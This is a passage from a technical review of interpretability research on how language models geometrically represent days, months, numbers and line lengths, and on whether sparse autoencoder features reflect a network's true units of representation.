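In *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) treat what a network represents as a set of values with a distance between each pair. For the days of the week, the obvious distance is the number of steps on the calendar, but for other contents the choice is less straightforward. They ask whether the activations have the same order as the values, and whether they also have the same distances.

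Modell and colleagues' best example is the years 1900 to 1999 in GPT-2 small. The activations lie along a winding curve in almost perfect order, with a rank correlation of 0.97. But distances along the curve don't match the number of years between them, because recent years are further apart. When Modell and colleagues placed each year at $\log(2019-\text{year})$, where 2019 is the year GPT-2 was released, the correlation between distances on this scale and distances along the curve rose to 0.99. On this scale, the decade from 1989 to 1999 is 4.6 times as long as the decade from 1900 to 1910. They tried it only after a scale in plain years had failed, so it would be worth checking whether the constant 2019 shifts for a model trained on older or newer text.

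These distances run along the curve, not straight from point to point. For two activations $v$ and $v'$ of length 1,

$$\|v-v'\|^2 = 2-2\cos\theta,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between them. Modell and colleagues assume that for nearby contents, $\cos\theta$ falls in proportion to the squared distance between the contents. Each small step along the curve is then proportional to a small step in content, and adding up the steps gives proportional lengths. This explains how a curve can bend a great deal and still match. However, an attention head compares two activations by something like a dot product, and no standard component of a transformer measures length along a curve. A match of this kind is evidence about the encoding, and it leaves open whether any consumer could detect it directly.

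### Distance as a consumer measures it

Suppose a consumer begins by multiplying activations by a matrix $W$. The distance between $h$ and $h'$ as this consumer measures it is

$$\|W(h-h')\|.$$

Let $W=(1\ \ 2)$, so that the consumer adds the first coordinate to twice the second. The Euclidean distance between the activations $(3,1)$ and $(-1,3)$ is 4.47, but both give an output of 5, so their distance for this consumer is 0. The Euclidean distance between $(3,1)$ and $(4,3)$ is 2.24, but their outputs are 5 and 10, so their distance for this consumer is 5.

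The rescaling argument does not undermine this measure. For a nonlinear consumer, the Jacobian replaces $W$. The Jacobian is the matrix of how much each output changes per small change in each input. It varies from point to point, so a researcher has to add up small distances along a path.

The drawback is that every consumer has its own distance. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) try to pick out a single metric, which they call the causal inner product. A language model scores each token in its vocabulary by the dot product of the final activation with that token's output vector. The rescaling argument applies to these dot products too, so we can't determine the angles between output vectors from the model's predictions.

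Park, Choe and Veitch therefore add a requirement. Concepts that can vary independently, such as whether a word is male or female and whether it is English or French, should have perpendicular directions. With some further assumptions, this leads them to

$$\langle u,v\rangle = u^\top \Sigma^{-1} v,$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the output vectors over the whole vocabulary. An invertible change to the output vectors doesn't affect this quantity. The requirement fixes which directions are perpendicular but not the scale along each of them, so using exactly $\Sigma^{-1}$ is partly a convention.

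Under the causal inner product, the squared distance between two final activations is $(h-h')^\top\Sigma(h-h')$, which is the variance, across the vocabulary, of the difference between each token's scores under the two activations. So this is another distance that depends on the component that reads the activations, in this case the output layer. An attention head in layer 6 may weight directions quite differently.

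The result also depends on which tokens go into $\Sigma$. Calculating $\Sigma$ from the seven day names alone would make the days exactly equidistant, however their output vectors were arranged, as long as those vectors were linearly independent. Using the whole vocabulary avoids this but gives every rare word fragment the same weight as "Monday".

### Adding with a circle and adding with a table

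A circle is a natural code for calendar arithmetic because of two identities from trigonometry:

$$\cos(a+b)=\cos a\cos b-\sin a\sin b,$$
$$\sin(a+b)=\sin a\cos b+\cos a\sin b.$$

Suppose that Monday is at angle zero and the network must compute the day four days after Friday. Friday and the offset are both four steps round the circle, so both have coordinates $(-0.901,-0.434)$. The identities give $0.812-0.188=0.623$ (allowing for rounding) and $0.391+0.391=0.782$, which are the coordinates of Tuesday. The sum wraps round the week without a separate operation. If the network then scores each day by its dot product with this point, Tuesday gets 1, and Monday and Wednesday each get 0.623.

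A network can also do this with one-hot codes for the day and the offset. Multiplying each coordinate of one code by each coordinate of the other gives 49 products, one for each combination of day and offset, and only the product for the given combination is 1. The network can look up the answer in a table with an entry for each combination. The table could hold 49 random answers just as easily. The circle needs only four products, and it gives the right answer for a combination left out of training, for which the table has no entry.

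The identities, like a rotation, need only equal steps. Nearness affects which wrong answers come closest to the right one, so a network's mistakes can provide more evidence about distance than its correct answers.

### Circles for days and months

There is good evidence that language models represent weekdays and months in circles. Engels and colleagues reported these circles in 2024, and several groups have found them since. The 2024 paper also claimed that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use the circles for modular addition, so an obvious guess was that they do it by the angle-sum method.

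Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, tested that guess in Llama-3.1-8B with questions such as "what month is six months after August?" They used training to find small subspaces where swapping activations between two prompts changes the answer predictably. At the last token, they could swap the starting month (August) or the offset (six) with over 95% success just before layer 18's MLP, the part of the layer that processes each token position separately. Just after the MLP, swapping the month mostly failed, but swapping the answer worked. The model seems to combine the month and offset in this MLP, but probes could not reliably find a circle for the answer at the last token until layers 22 to 25.

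At layer 18, the model computes an ordinary sum. When Feucht and colleagues moved the answer subspace from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". Moving it in the other direction made the model output 14. The sums 9 and 21 stayed distinct, although both correspond to September. For month questions that the model got wrong, moving the subspace into an addition prompt still produced the correct sum 63% of the time, so many of the model's errors must come from converting the sum into a month.

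The sum involves circles with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 instead of 7 or 12. Feucht and colleagues traced much of the computation to 28 neurons, about 0.2% of that MLP. Setting these neurons to zero cut addition accuracy from 95% to 24%, and accuracy was 86% when they were the only neurons kept in the layer's MLP. On the calendar tasks, about 17 of them multiply a signal from the starting value by a signal from the offset, the kind of product used in the angle-sum identities. Steering with these circles also changed the model's answers about months, days and hours, but only when Feucht and colleagues made the circles ten times their usual size.

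This need not contradict the interventions by Engels and colleagues. The model might use an activation's position on the month circle only to identify the month, before converting August into 8. Changing that position could then change the answer even if the model doesn't use the distances between months on the circle. However, Feucht and colleagues studied only forward addition in one model. Models might use the circle differently for other questions, such as how many months separate July from September.

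### Steering along a curve

If later computations respond to position on a curve, moving an activation along the curve should change the output gradually and in order, while moving it in a straight line between two points on the curve should not. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) compared these two kinds of movement in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, mainly at layer 28 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B. They averaged the activations for each answer and drew a smooth curve through the averages, then did the same for the model's output probabilities.

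| Task | Correlation with distances between outputs, along the curve | The same, straight across | Departure from normal outputs, along the curve | The same, straight across |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 | 5.21 | 13.49 |

The last two columns measure how far the steered outputs strayed from the model's unsteered outputs. Steering along the curve moved probability from Monday through Tuesday and Wednesday to Thursday, while steering along the straight path made it jump between days that aren't adjacent. Wurgaft and colleagues also searched for activations that would make the outputs change in the normal way. The paths they found were closer to the activation curve than a straight line was ($R^2$ of 0.77 against 0.42 for weekdays).

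The order of the outputs is weaker evidence than it looks. A lookup that assigned each activation to the nearest of the seven days would also output Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday along the curve, and its output would jump on a straight path near the centre. Gradual change between days would be harder for a lookup to produce, but layer 28 is so close to the output that little computation remains, and turning scores into probabilities smooths the result anyway.

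Gupta and colleagues therefore steered the weekday activation at layer 2 and measured the effect at layer 28. Even with the prompts from Wurgaft and colleagues, the later activation changed in steps, hardly moving near each day and changing quickly in between. They also calculated the overall size of the Jacobian around the ring and found seven regions of low sensitivity, one for each day, stretching outwards from the ring like spokes. Part of this pattern came from the scores for weekday names, but a weaker version remained when they excluded those names from the output.

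They looked for anything that might occupy the gaps:

- **Time of day.** Mentioning a clock time moved the activation at most 6.3° round the ring, when neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" moved it about as far. Steering halfway to the next day changed the model's prediction of an hour by less than 0.02 hours, but equally large steering in a separate "late–early" direction changed it by one to two hours.
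- **Uncertainty.** Prompts that hesitated between two days moved the activation inwards, towards the centre, and not round towards the other day.
- **Ordinary text.** Across web excerpts ending in a weekday, activations for the same day were widely scattered. Most of the scatter disappeared once Gupta and colleagues removed the shift that each context gave to all seven days.

These results count against the suggestion by Engels and colleagues that the circle represents time continuously. They don't rule out metric structure among the seven days, since seven discrete states can still have calendar distances between them. But a lookup would be more likely than a rotation to produce a response in steps. Gupta and colleagues caution that researchers don't yet know what causes regions of low sensitivity, and that a concept with only seven values may be unusually likely to show them.

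Concepts with more values are therefore a better test. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) describes steering a language model from predicting numbers around 300 to numbers around 700. It reports that a straight path made the predictions much more spread out on the way, while a curved path kept their spread roughly constant. *Curveball Steering* (2026) reports similar results for models of up to 4 billion parameters, with curved steering having the largest advantage where the activations curve most. In *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026) describe straight and curved steering as shortest paths under different metrics, and learn the curve without labelled averages. On this description, steering in a straight line also assumes a metric, the Euclidean one.

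Wurgaft and colleagues extended their method to a small video model of a car in a valley. They calculated the "output" probabilities from distances between activations, which partly guaranteed a match between activations and outputs. The decoded pictures are more convincing. The car moved smoothly uphill when the activations followed the curve, but blurred and then jumped when they followed the straight path.

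### Helices and digits for numbers

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, argue that three mid-sized models represent a number $a$ by a straight line combined with several circles. The activation is approximately a linear function of $a$ itself and of

$$\cos\frac{2\pi a}{T},\quad \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T}\qquad\text{for } T=2,5,10,100.$$

*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* describes number representations made up of a line and several circles. It calls this structure a generalised helix, because a line and one circle together make a helix. The paper uses interventions to show that the structure matters for addition, and proposes that the models add by the angle-sum method.

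Levy and Geva (2025), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, argue that models represent each digit of a number on a separate circle. They start from the observation that models' wrong answers tend to have incorrect digits scattered throughout rather than being numerically close to the correct answer. They also support their account with probes and interventions.

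The two codes imply different distances. If every circle has radius 1 and we ignore the straight line, the distances are as follows.

| Pair of numbers | Digit circles | Helix circles |
|---|---|---|
| 18 and 19 | 0.62 | 2.40 |
| 19 and 20 | 0.87 | 2.40 |
| 19 and 29 | 0.62 | 0.62 |

Neither code spaces numbers much like a number line. On the helix circles, 19 is far closer to 29 than to 18, because numbers ten apart agree on three of the four circles. The helix's linear part would reverse this only if each step along it were longer than about 0.23. Whether a helix has the metric of a number line therefore depends on the relative sizes of its parts, and a probe that rescales those parts would hide their relative sizes.

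The accounts are also hard to tell apart with probes. The circle for the units digit is the helix's circle of period 10. A linear probe on the circle for the tens digit could recover about 97% of the variation in the circle of period 100, since both complete one turn every hundred numbers. The useful comparisons are at the boundaries between tens, because the tens-digit circle puts 10 and 19 at the same point, while the circle of period 100 separates them and puts 19 right beside 20.

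Feucht and colleagues provide independent evidence that a model uses codes of this general kind, since the neurons they studied work with base-10 periods. When they moved a sum of 14 from a calendar question into an addition prompt, the probabilities of both 14 and 114 rose. This fits a helix with a weak linear component, because 14 and 114 have the same position on every circle, but it also fits a digit code with the hundreds digit missing.

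### Counting characters in a line

The strongest evidence that models use metric structure comes from a task with many more values. Some text has line breaks at a fixed width, and a model predicting the next token has to anticipate them. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. In the main example, the width is 50 characters and the current line has reached 42. The word "tin" would fit, bringing the line to 46, but "aluminum" would bring it to 51, so the model has to start a new line.

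A linear probe predicts the number of characters in the line almost perfectly after layer 1 ($R^2=0.985$). Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150 and found that the averages lie on a twisting curve rather than a straight line, with six dimensions capturing 95% of the variation. The counts are also represented by ten sparse dictionary features, which cover overlapping ranges that get wider as the count increases. As a result, 10 is easier to distinguish from 15 than 110 is from 115, so the metric is not simply the difference between the counts.

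To test whether the model uses the curve, they first removed the subspace that contains it. This greatly increased the model's errors when the next token was a line break, but had little effect otherwise. They then replaced the average activation for 42 characters with the average for other counts, which changed whether the model broke the line, even when they changed only the six dimensions.

These interventions show that the model uses the count, and the attention heads provide evidence that it uses the curve. According to Gurnee and colleagues, some heads rotate the curve for the current count so that it lines up with the curve for the line width at a particular offset. A head's score is then high when the difference between the count and the line width falls within a certain range. Several heads with different offsets together estimate how many characters remain on the line. The model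 represents that estimate and the length of the next word in almost perpendicular directions, so a single linear boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't.

A lookup table is a much less plausible explanation here than for the days of the week. A head that reads only the six-dimensional subspaces compares them through a 6 × 6 matrix, which has 36 entries. A table of scores for 150 counts and 150 widths would have 22,500, so the head can't store a separate score for every pair and has to rely on how the counts are arranged. The head might also use dimensions outside the subspace, but those contain only 5% of the variation. This case also meets Shea's condition for structural representation, since the head compares two activations.

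### Shapes inherited from the statistics of text

The representations of the months can form a circle even in a model that never does arithmetic. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) explains this by how often words occur near one another. In the paper's data, how often two months occur together depends mainly on the interval between them. In a table of these frequencies, each row is therefore roughly the previous row shifted by one place. The principal directions of any such table are sine and cosine waves. Word-embedding models, which learn one vector per word from these statistics, keep the largest waves, and these place the months around a circle.

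The seven days of the week make this easy to see. If their statistics have the same symmetry, there are three pairs of waves,

$$\cos\frac{2\pi nk}{7},\quad \sin\frac{2\pi nk}{7}\qquad\text{for } n=1,2,3,$$

where $k$ is the number of the day. Each pair arranges the days on a circle, in steps of one, two or three places. If the three circles are the same size, all the days are equally far apart, and the result is the one-hot code, apart from a shift and a rotation. If days occur together less and less often as the interval grows, the circle with single steps is the largest, and the familiar weekday circle emerges. The circle code and the one-hot code are therefore two ends of a range.

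The shape is robust to missing data. Karkada and colleagues took co-occurrence statistics from Wikipedia and deleted every entry that paired two months. The months still formed a circle in 1,000-dimensional embeddings, because words such as "ski" and "beach" also vary with the seasons. The predicted shapes match those inside large language models.

This suggests that some shapes begin as by-products of learning which words occur together. On the encoding view, they are still metric formats, whatever the reason they exist. For someone who also requires that the network use the shape, the shape alone is now very weak evidence of a metric format, because we would expect to see it whether or not the network used it. A network could still come to rely on a shape that began as a by-product.

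The explanation from word statistics fits some shapes better than others. Gurnee and colleagues found that many attention heads together build the curve for the number of characters in a line, which is not a word with neighbours in the training text. In some experiments, Wurgaft and colleagues assigned arbitrary words to the squares of a grid and showed the model a random walk between them. The activations came to reflect the grid within a single prompt. The usual statistics of those words can't explain this, although the statistics of the prompt might.

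Modell and colleagues suggest that curvature, which can look like a distortion of the number line, may also make a representation a better code for the layers that read it. If a value $z$ is represented along a straight line, a weighted sum of coordinates can produce only linear functions of $z$. If the curve bends so that other coordinates follow $z^2$ and $z^3$, a weighted sum can produce any cubic.

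### Organised structure that the answer does not depend on

In *Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) found both used and unused structure in the same activations. Their prompts say that a conference runs between months $A$ and $B$, and that the same length of time separates month $C$ from a month $D$, which the model has to supply. The answer is $D=C+(B-A)$, counting round the year, so January, March and May give July. Llama-3.1-8B ranked the right month first 62% of the time and in its top three 85% of the time.

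They varied the three months independently and divided each activation at the last token into parts that depend on $A$ alone, on $B$ alone, and so on. To isolate what depends on $A$ and $B$ jointly, they averaged over $C$ and then subtracted the overall mean and the separate effects of $A$ and $B$. A similar subtraction leaves a part that depends on all three months.

The pairwise part for $A$ and $B$ varied mainly with the difference $B-A$, and the parts for the other two pairs varied with their own differences, even though the task needs only $B-A$. From around layers 17 and 18, the three-way part became organised by the answer, $D$.

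Arora and colleagues then removed each part in turn. Removing the part for $A$ and $B$ sharply reduced accuracy around layers 15 to 17, and removing the three-way part did so from about layer 18. Removing either of the other pairwise parts barely affected accuracy, even though both had the kind of structure that might suggest a mechanism. The pairwise structure also appeared in control prompts that contained the months without the task, as Karkada and colleagues' explanation would predict, but the organisation by $D$ did not appear in them.

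Keeping only the mean and the three-way part in later layers raised accuracy above that of the unmodified model, perhaps because the other parts interfere. Replacing the part for $A$ and $B$ with one from prompts about hours instead of months caused little loss of accuracy. Since the later computation works with either version, it probably responds to the difference itself and not to particular pairs of months.

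In a steering experiment, shifting the activation from the average for one value of $B-A$ to the average for another moved the model's prediction by the corresponding number of months, which shows that the model uses $B-A$. However, every shift was between two of only twelve possible differences, so a later part of the model could respond the same way by looking up each difference in a twelve-row table. The experiment therefore does not show that the model treats a difference of three months as closer to four than to eight.

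## What sparse autoencoders show about the units of a representation

Researchers who find that a network represents the months as a circle or line length as a curve usually know in advance which property to look for. Sparse autoencoders can be used without choosing a property first, because they learn a dictionary of directions from the activations alone. Researchers often treat these directions as the network's own units of representation, so that a complete dictionary would list everything the network represents. Most of the evidence for this claim about format comes from sparse autoencoders, whose design already assumes that the claim is true.

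### What the training objective assumes

A sparse autoencoder reconstructs a representation as a sum of directions, each multiplied by a strength. Training penalises both reconstruction error and the total strength. The assumed format is therefore a sum of a few directions, each either absent or present to some degree. Because strengths can't be negative, the two ends of a scale, such as hot and cold, need separate directions even if they lie on one line.

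Training a sparse autoencoder fits sums of a few directions to the activations, whether or not the network's code has that form. With enough directions, the fit will be accurate. In the extreme case, a dictionary with one direction for every activation in the data would reconstruct each activation perfectly from a single direction. Good reconstruction therefore shows that sums of a few directions can approximate the activations, but not that the network builds them that way.

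The circle code for the days of the week shows how the penalty can go wrong by favouring one feature per day. Four directions of length 1 (right, left, up and down) are enough to reconstruct all seven days. Tuesday, for example, is 0.623 of "right" plus 0.782 of "up", for a penalty of 1.405. Seven directions of length 1, one pointing at each day, also reconstruct everything, but the penalty for each day is then exactly 1. This is the lowest penalty that any dictionary of length-1 directions can give for a point at distance 1 from the centre.

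An autoencoder trained on the one-hot code would also learn one feature per day, and its list of strengths for Tuesday would be the same as in the circle case, a 1 in one place and zeros elsewhere. Someone who inspected the features one at a time would find the same seven in both networks. The circular arrangement of the days is preserved only in the angles between the features' directions, which are about 51° for neighbouring days in the circle code and 90° for every pair in the one-hot code.

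The sum code for coloured shapes has the same problem. A dictionary with separate directions for red, blue, square and triangle represents a red square with red and square each at strength 1, for a total of 2. A dictionary with one direction for each of the four colour-shape combinations needs only one direction, at strength 1.414.

| Code | Dictionary | Directions | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
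| Circle | Right, left, up, down | 4 | 1.27 |
| Circle | One for each day | 7 | 1 |
| Sum code | One for each colour and each shape | 4 | 2 |
| Sum code | One for each combination | 4 | 1.41 |

All four dictionaries reconstruct perfectly. In the last case, the autoencoder represents the sum code as if it were the pair code, and its dictionary no longer includes the reusable parts. With more colours and shapes, a dictionary of combinations needs far more directions than a dictionary of parts, so whether the units look like parts or wholes can depend on the dictionary size the researcher chose.

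### How the encoder limits what it can find

The objective doesn't specify how to calculate the strengths. A sparse autoencoder calculates them with a single layer, and *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) shows that the choice of layer adds further assumptions. A ReLU feature is active only on one side of a flat boundary in activation space. The same is true of a JumpReLU feature, whose strength is also set to zero below a learned threshold. Both suit concepts that a flat boundary can separate from everything else. TopK autoencoders keep only the $k$ strongest directions for each activation, so whether a feature is active depends on the strengths of the others. They suit concepts that lie at different angles from the origin and that all need the same number of directions.

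Hindupur and colleagues tested sparse autoencoders on clusters of points in a plane, with each cluster representing a concept. They scored features by F1, which is 1 when a feature fires for every point in its cluster and for no others. ReLU and JumpReLU features reached 1 for a cluster that a straight line could separate from the rest, but no more than 0.5 for one that no straight line could separate. In another test, five clusters in a 128-dimensional space varied along 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions respectively. The TopK autoencoders explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when $k$ was larger than the number of dimensions the cluster varied along.

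Hindupur and colleagues also built an autoencoder called SpaDE, whose features respond to an activation's distance from stored points. It scored 1 on both kinds of cluster in the plane. On activations from an image model, it had perfect features for a few of the ten classes, including French horns and petrol pumps. SpaDE relies on its own assumption that distance separates concepts, and they present it as an example of designing for a known geometry rather than as the best autoencoder. However, researchers usually train an autoencoder because they don't know the geometry.

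### Curves in pieces

Real language models show the same splitting as the toy circle. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) distinguish two ways a dictionary can represent a curve. It can capture the curve with a small, fixed group of directions that are active all the way along it, with strengths that change smoothly, or it can tile the curve with directions that each cover one stretch.

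Researchers trained five types of autoencoder on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B and analysed only those that explained more than 85% of the variance in the activations. Reconstructing a curve in the activations took many more features than the curve had dimensions. The features mostly responded to local, overlapping ranges of the curve. On the curve for days of the week, individual features responded to individual days. On the curve for years, most autoencoders had some features that fired for years with the same last digit and others that carried information about the decade.

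Since the geometry survives in the dictionary as a whole, Bhalla and colleagues try to recover it by grouping features after training. Engels and colleagues had grouped features by the angle between their directions, but features that cover different parts of one curve need not point in similar directions. Bhalla and colleagues use a model from physics instead. With $s_i=1$ when feature $i$ is active and $-1$ when it is not, they fit

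$$p(s)\propto \exp\Big(\sum_{i<j}J_{ij}s_is_j+\sum_i h_is_i\Big).$$

The term $h_i$ accounts for how often a feature fires overall, and $J_{ij}$ measures how strongly two features tend to fire together or exclude each other, controlling for the other features. In a small test with three features each for colours, days and temperatures, these couplings clearly separated the three groups, but the angles did not. A simpler measure of how often features fire together did about as well as the couplings. Applied to a whole dictionary, the method also found a previously unlabelled curve that tracks the degree of measurement error and imprecision in scientific text.

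Bhalla and colleagues call this grouping a workaround, because many features respond to more than one thing, which makes the groups less distinct. The grouping also shows which features belong together but not what shape they form. Seven features for the days of the week would be equally mutually exclusive whether they came from a circle or a one-hot code. Distinguishing the two requires going back to the activations, and Bhalla and colleagues found that projecting these onto the space spanned by a group showed the curve most faithfully.

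### Do the same features come back?

If dictionary features were the network's own units, a second autoencoder trained on the same activations should learn the same features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two autoencoders on one MLP of Pythia 160M, a small language model. Each had 32,768 features, and both were trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, so only their random starting weights differed. An algorithm paired the features of one with those of the other to maximize their average cosine similarity (1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle). Paulo and Belrose counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder vectors had the same partner, each with a cosine of at least 0.7.

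"Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features" compares autoencoders that differ only in their random seed. Two autoencoders trained on the same Pythia activations shared only 42% of their features, and larger ones trained on Llama 3 8B shared only 30%. Across nine autoencoders trained on the Pythia activations, about 35% of the features in any one appeared in none of the others. Some of the unmatched features were easy to interpret. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, yet the closest counterpart that could be paired with it in another autoencoder was almost at a right angle to it.

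How much the dictionaries overlap depends on how researchers train them. Larger dictionaries overlapped less, and longer training increased the overlap. ReLU autoencoders with a penalty on total activation strength overlapped more than TopK ones, and earlier studies found that smaller ReLU dictionaries for GPT-2 shared over 90% of their features. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up activation space, but not a universal list of what the model uses.

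A failure to match could mean that a feature was noise, or that two dictionaries had divided the same region differently. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, tried to tell which by training 96 TopK autoencoders on layer 7 of GPT-2. A typical feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, but this average hides a split, since most features came back either nearly every time or hardly ever. (The overlap is higher than in Pythia, but the dictionaries were half the size and the comparison used only decoder vectors.)

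The unstable features, which reappeared in at most 5% of runs, fired less often than the stable ones, and removing them harmed reconstruction and next-token prediction far less than removing a quarter as many stable features. Automatic descriptions mentioned substrings of words for 38.9% of unstable features, compared with 11.3% of stable ones. The unstable features from different runs still occupied much the same region of activation space, which suggests that the runs produced different directions within a shared region. However, the region's effective dimension is about 60% of the whole space, so some overlap between runs would occur by chance.

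Bhalla and colleagues suggest that curves could cause this instability because there are many equally good ways to tile one, but a flat circle could hardly do so by itself. If two dictionaries each cover a plane with four evenly spaced directions, every direction in one is within 45° of a direction in the other, which gives a cosine of at least 0.707 and counts as a match. The ambiguity has to involve more dimensions. In three dimensions, $(1,1,1)/\sqrt{3}$ has a cosine of only 0.577 with the nearest of the six directions along the axes.

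Features also change with the size of the dictionary. According to Gerasimov and colleagues, Leask and colleagues showed this in 2025 and also showed that researchers can merge features from different dictionaries. Leask and colleagues argued that features are not canonical units of analysis, which any good decomposition would find. Paulo and Belrose mention a related finding that a second autoencoder can break the features of the first into more specific ones. The sum code would behave this way too, since a feature for red squares splits into one for red and one for square.

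Even perfect agreement between runs would not establish that the learned features are the units of the representation. Every autoencoder trained on the seven points of the circle should learn one feature per day, but this agreement would show only that they all minimise the same penalty.

### Features in untrained networks and in probes

Many researchers judge a dictionary by whether its features make sense to people. Heap and colleagues tested this standard in 2025 by training autoencoders on transformers with random weights. Gerasimov and colleagues report that the features still received plausible automatic descriptions. Even a random network gives the same word the same starting vector each time, so its activations keep some of the structure of the text, which a dictionary can capture. A sensible description therefore isn't evidence that the network learned the feature. Showing that requires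 a comparison with an untrained network, like the one Hewitt and Manning made for their syntax probe.

Whether the features are useful is a more demanding test. If a network uses the features in the dictionary, a probe trained on a few of them should need less data than one trained on the whole activation. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a headline was on the front page, mostly with Gemma-2-9B. For each task, they selected up to 128 features whose average strength differed most between the two classes and trained a linear probe on them. They compared these probes with five standard methods applied to the raw activations.

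The study mainly tested whether a researcher who picked the best method on validation data would do better with autoencoder probes among the options. With plenty of balanced data, the researcher would have picked an autoencoder probe for 14 of the 113 tasks and done slightly worse overall than without that option. Autoencoder probes also didn't help on average when there were few examples (as few as two), one class was rare, or some training labels were wrong. They also often generalised worse than ordinary linear probes to altered data, such as text translated into another language.

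One reason seems to be that some of the selected features were irrelevant. In detecting the phrase "living room", for example, one of the top eight features was for materials used in scientific experiments. Performance on translated text improved slightly with only the feature that another language model rated most relevant.

These results are evidence against the claim that current dictionaries isolate the variables a network uses, but they don't refute it. People chose the 113 properties, and a network may have no unit for a property such as being on the front page. An autoencoder that reconstructs imperfectly also loses some information, which puts any probe that relies on its features at a disadvantage.

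### A dictionary that hides its own structure

Suppose that a model represents "the actor will see the chef" with a tensor product representation. This gives each word a vector $f$ (the filler) and each grammatical position a vector $r$ (the role), multiplies every coordinate of one by every coordinate of the other, and adds the resulting tables. Zhang and McCoy show that both linear probes and sparse autoencoders follow from a code of this kind. They model an activation as

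$$h=W\,\mathrm{vec}(E)+b,\qquad E=\sum_i f_i r_i^\top,$$

where $\mathrm{vec}$ writes the table $E$ as one long list. As long as the role vectors are linearly independent, there is a vector $u$ for each role whose dot product is 1 with that role and 0 with the others. Multiplying by it extracts one word:

$$E\,u_{\text{subject}}=f_{\text{actor}}.$$

To read the subject from $h$, one subtracts $b$, approximately inverts $W$ and multiplies by $u_{\text{subject}}$. Comparing the result with the vector of every known word gives a linear probe for the subject. Comparing it with only one word gives

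$$f_{\text{actor}}^\top E\,u_{\text{subject}},$$

which, after a ReLU, is the strength of an autoencoder feature for "actor as subject". A probe for the subject and a set of autoencoder features for subjects are therefore the same calculation, arranged differently.

A small example shows what the dictionary hides. Suppose "actor" is $(2,1)$, "chef" is $(1,2)$, subject is $(1,0)$ and object is $(0,1)$, and each product of a word vector and a role vector is written as a list of four numbers.

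| Word | As subject | As object |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | (2,1,0,0) | (0,0,2,1) |
| Chef | (1,2,0,0) | (0,0,1,2) |

A dictionary lists these as four features. The two features for "actor" are at right angles, so neither one on its own suggests that they share a part. Their connection is visible across the whole table, where the same rule turns each subject vector into the matching object vector. A researcher who reads only the list would mistake a compositional code for a collection of unrelated word–role pairs.

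Zhang and McCoy tested the derivation on sentences made from five verbs and 77 occupations, which served as both subjects and objects. They fitted a tensor product code to each model's sentence representations. From this code they calculated, rather than trained, an autoencoder with one feature for each of the 159 word–role pairs, and they compared it with trained autoencoders. In the table, $R^2$ measures how well an autoencoder reconstructs the representations. Feature quality is the chance that a feature is stronger for a sentence that contains its word–role pair than for one that doesn't, so a random feature would score 50%.

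| Model | Autoencoder | $R^2$ | Feature quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT | Trained, top-k | 0.980 | 72.5% |
| ModernBERT | Trained with word–role labels | 0.968 | 99.99% |
| ModernBERT | Constructed | 0.929 | 99.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | Trained, top-k | 0.971 | 94.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | Trained with word–role labels | 0.998 | 99.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | Constructed | 0.993 | 94.9% |

The constructed autoencoder had an advantage in the ModernBERT comparison, where the gap was between 72.5% and 99.8%, because it started with a list of the right pairs, while the top-k autoencoder had to discover its features. The autoencoders trained with labels are a fairer comparison, and they match or beat the constructed ones on quality. The quality score also depends only on how a feature ranks sentences. In the small example, the feature for "actor as subject" would score 100% even though its strength is 5 when the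 subject is "actor" and 4 when it is "chef".

For Qwen3-8B, the fitted tensor product code explains only about 71% of the variation in activations, although the autoencoder built from it explains 99%. The code has to predict an activation from three words, whereas the autoencoder receives the activation and only has to copy it. The autoencoder can therefore reproduce variation that the code fails to predict, so its good reconstruction is again little evidence about the format.

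A more basic limit on what the fit can show is the code's flexibility. Zhang and McCoy gave the 82 words vectors of at least 128 dimensions, which lets $W$ assign an unrelated vector to every word–role pair. The tensor product code is then as flexible as a plain sum of 159 separate features. A good fit to sentences made of familiar pairs therefore supports the claim that the contributions of subject, verb and object add up, but it doesn't show that "actor" contributes a shared part as both subject and object. Testing that requires pairs left out of the fit, and Zhang and McCoy report that the fitted code did generalise to such pairs in an exploratory experiment.

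### What the patching comparison adds

Zhang and McCoy also used the code to intervene on three language models. One prompt read "the linguist will see the student. the student will be seen by the", and another had "actor" in place of "linguist". They compared standard activation patching between the two prompts with a version that calculates the replacement activation by adding the difference the fitted code predicts between the two subjects. For both methods, they measured how far the model's prediction shifted towards the other prompt's answer.

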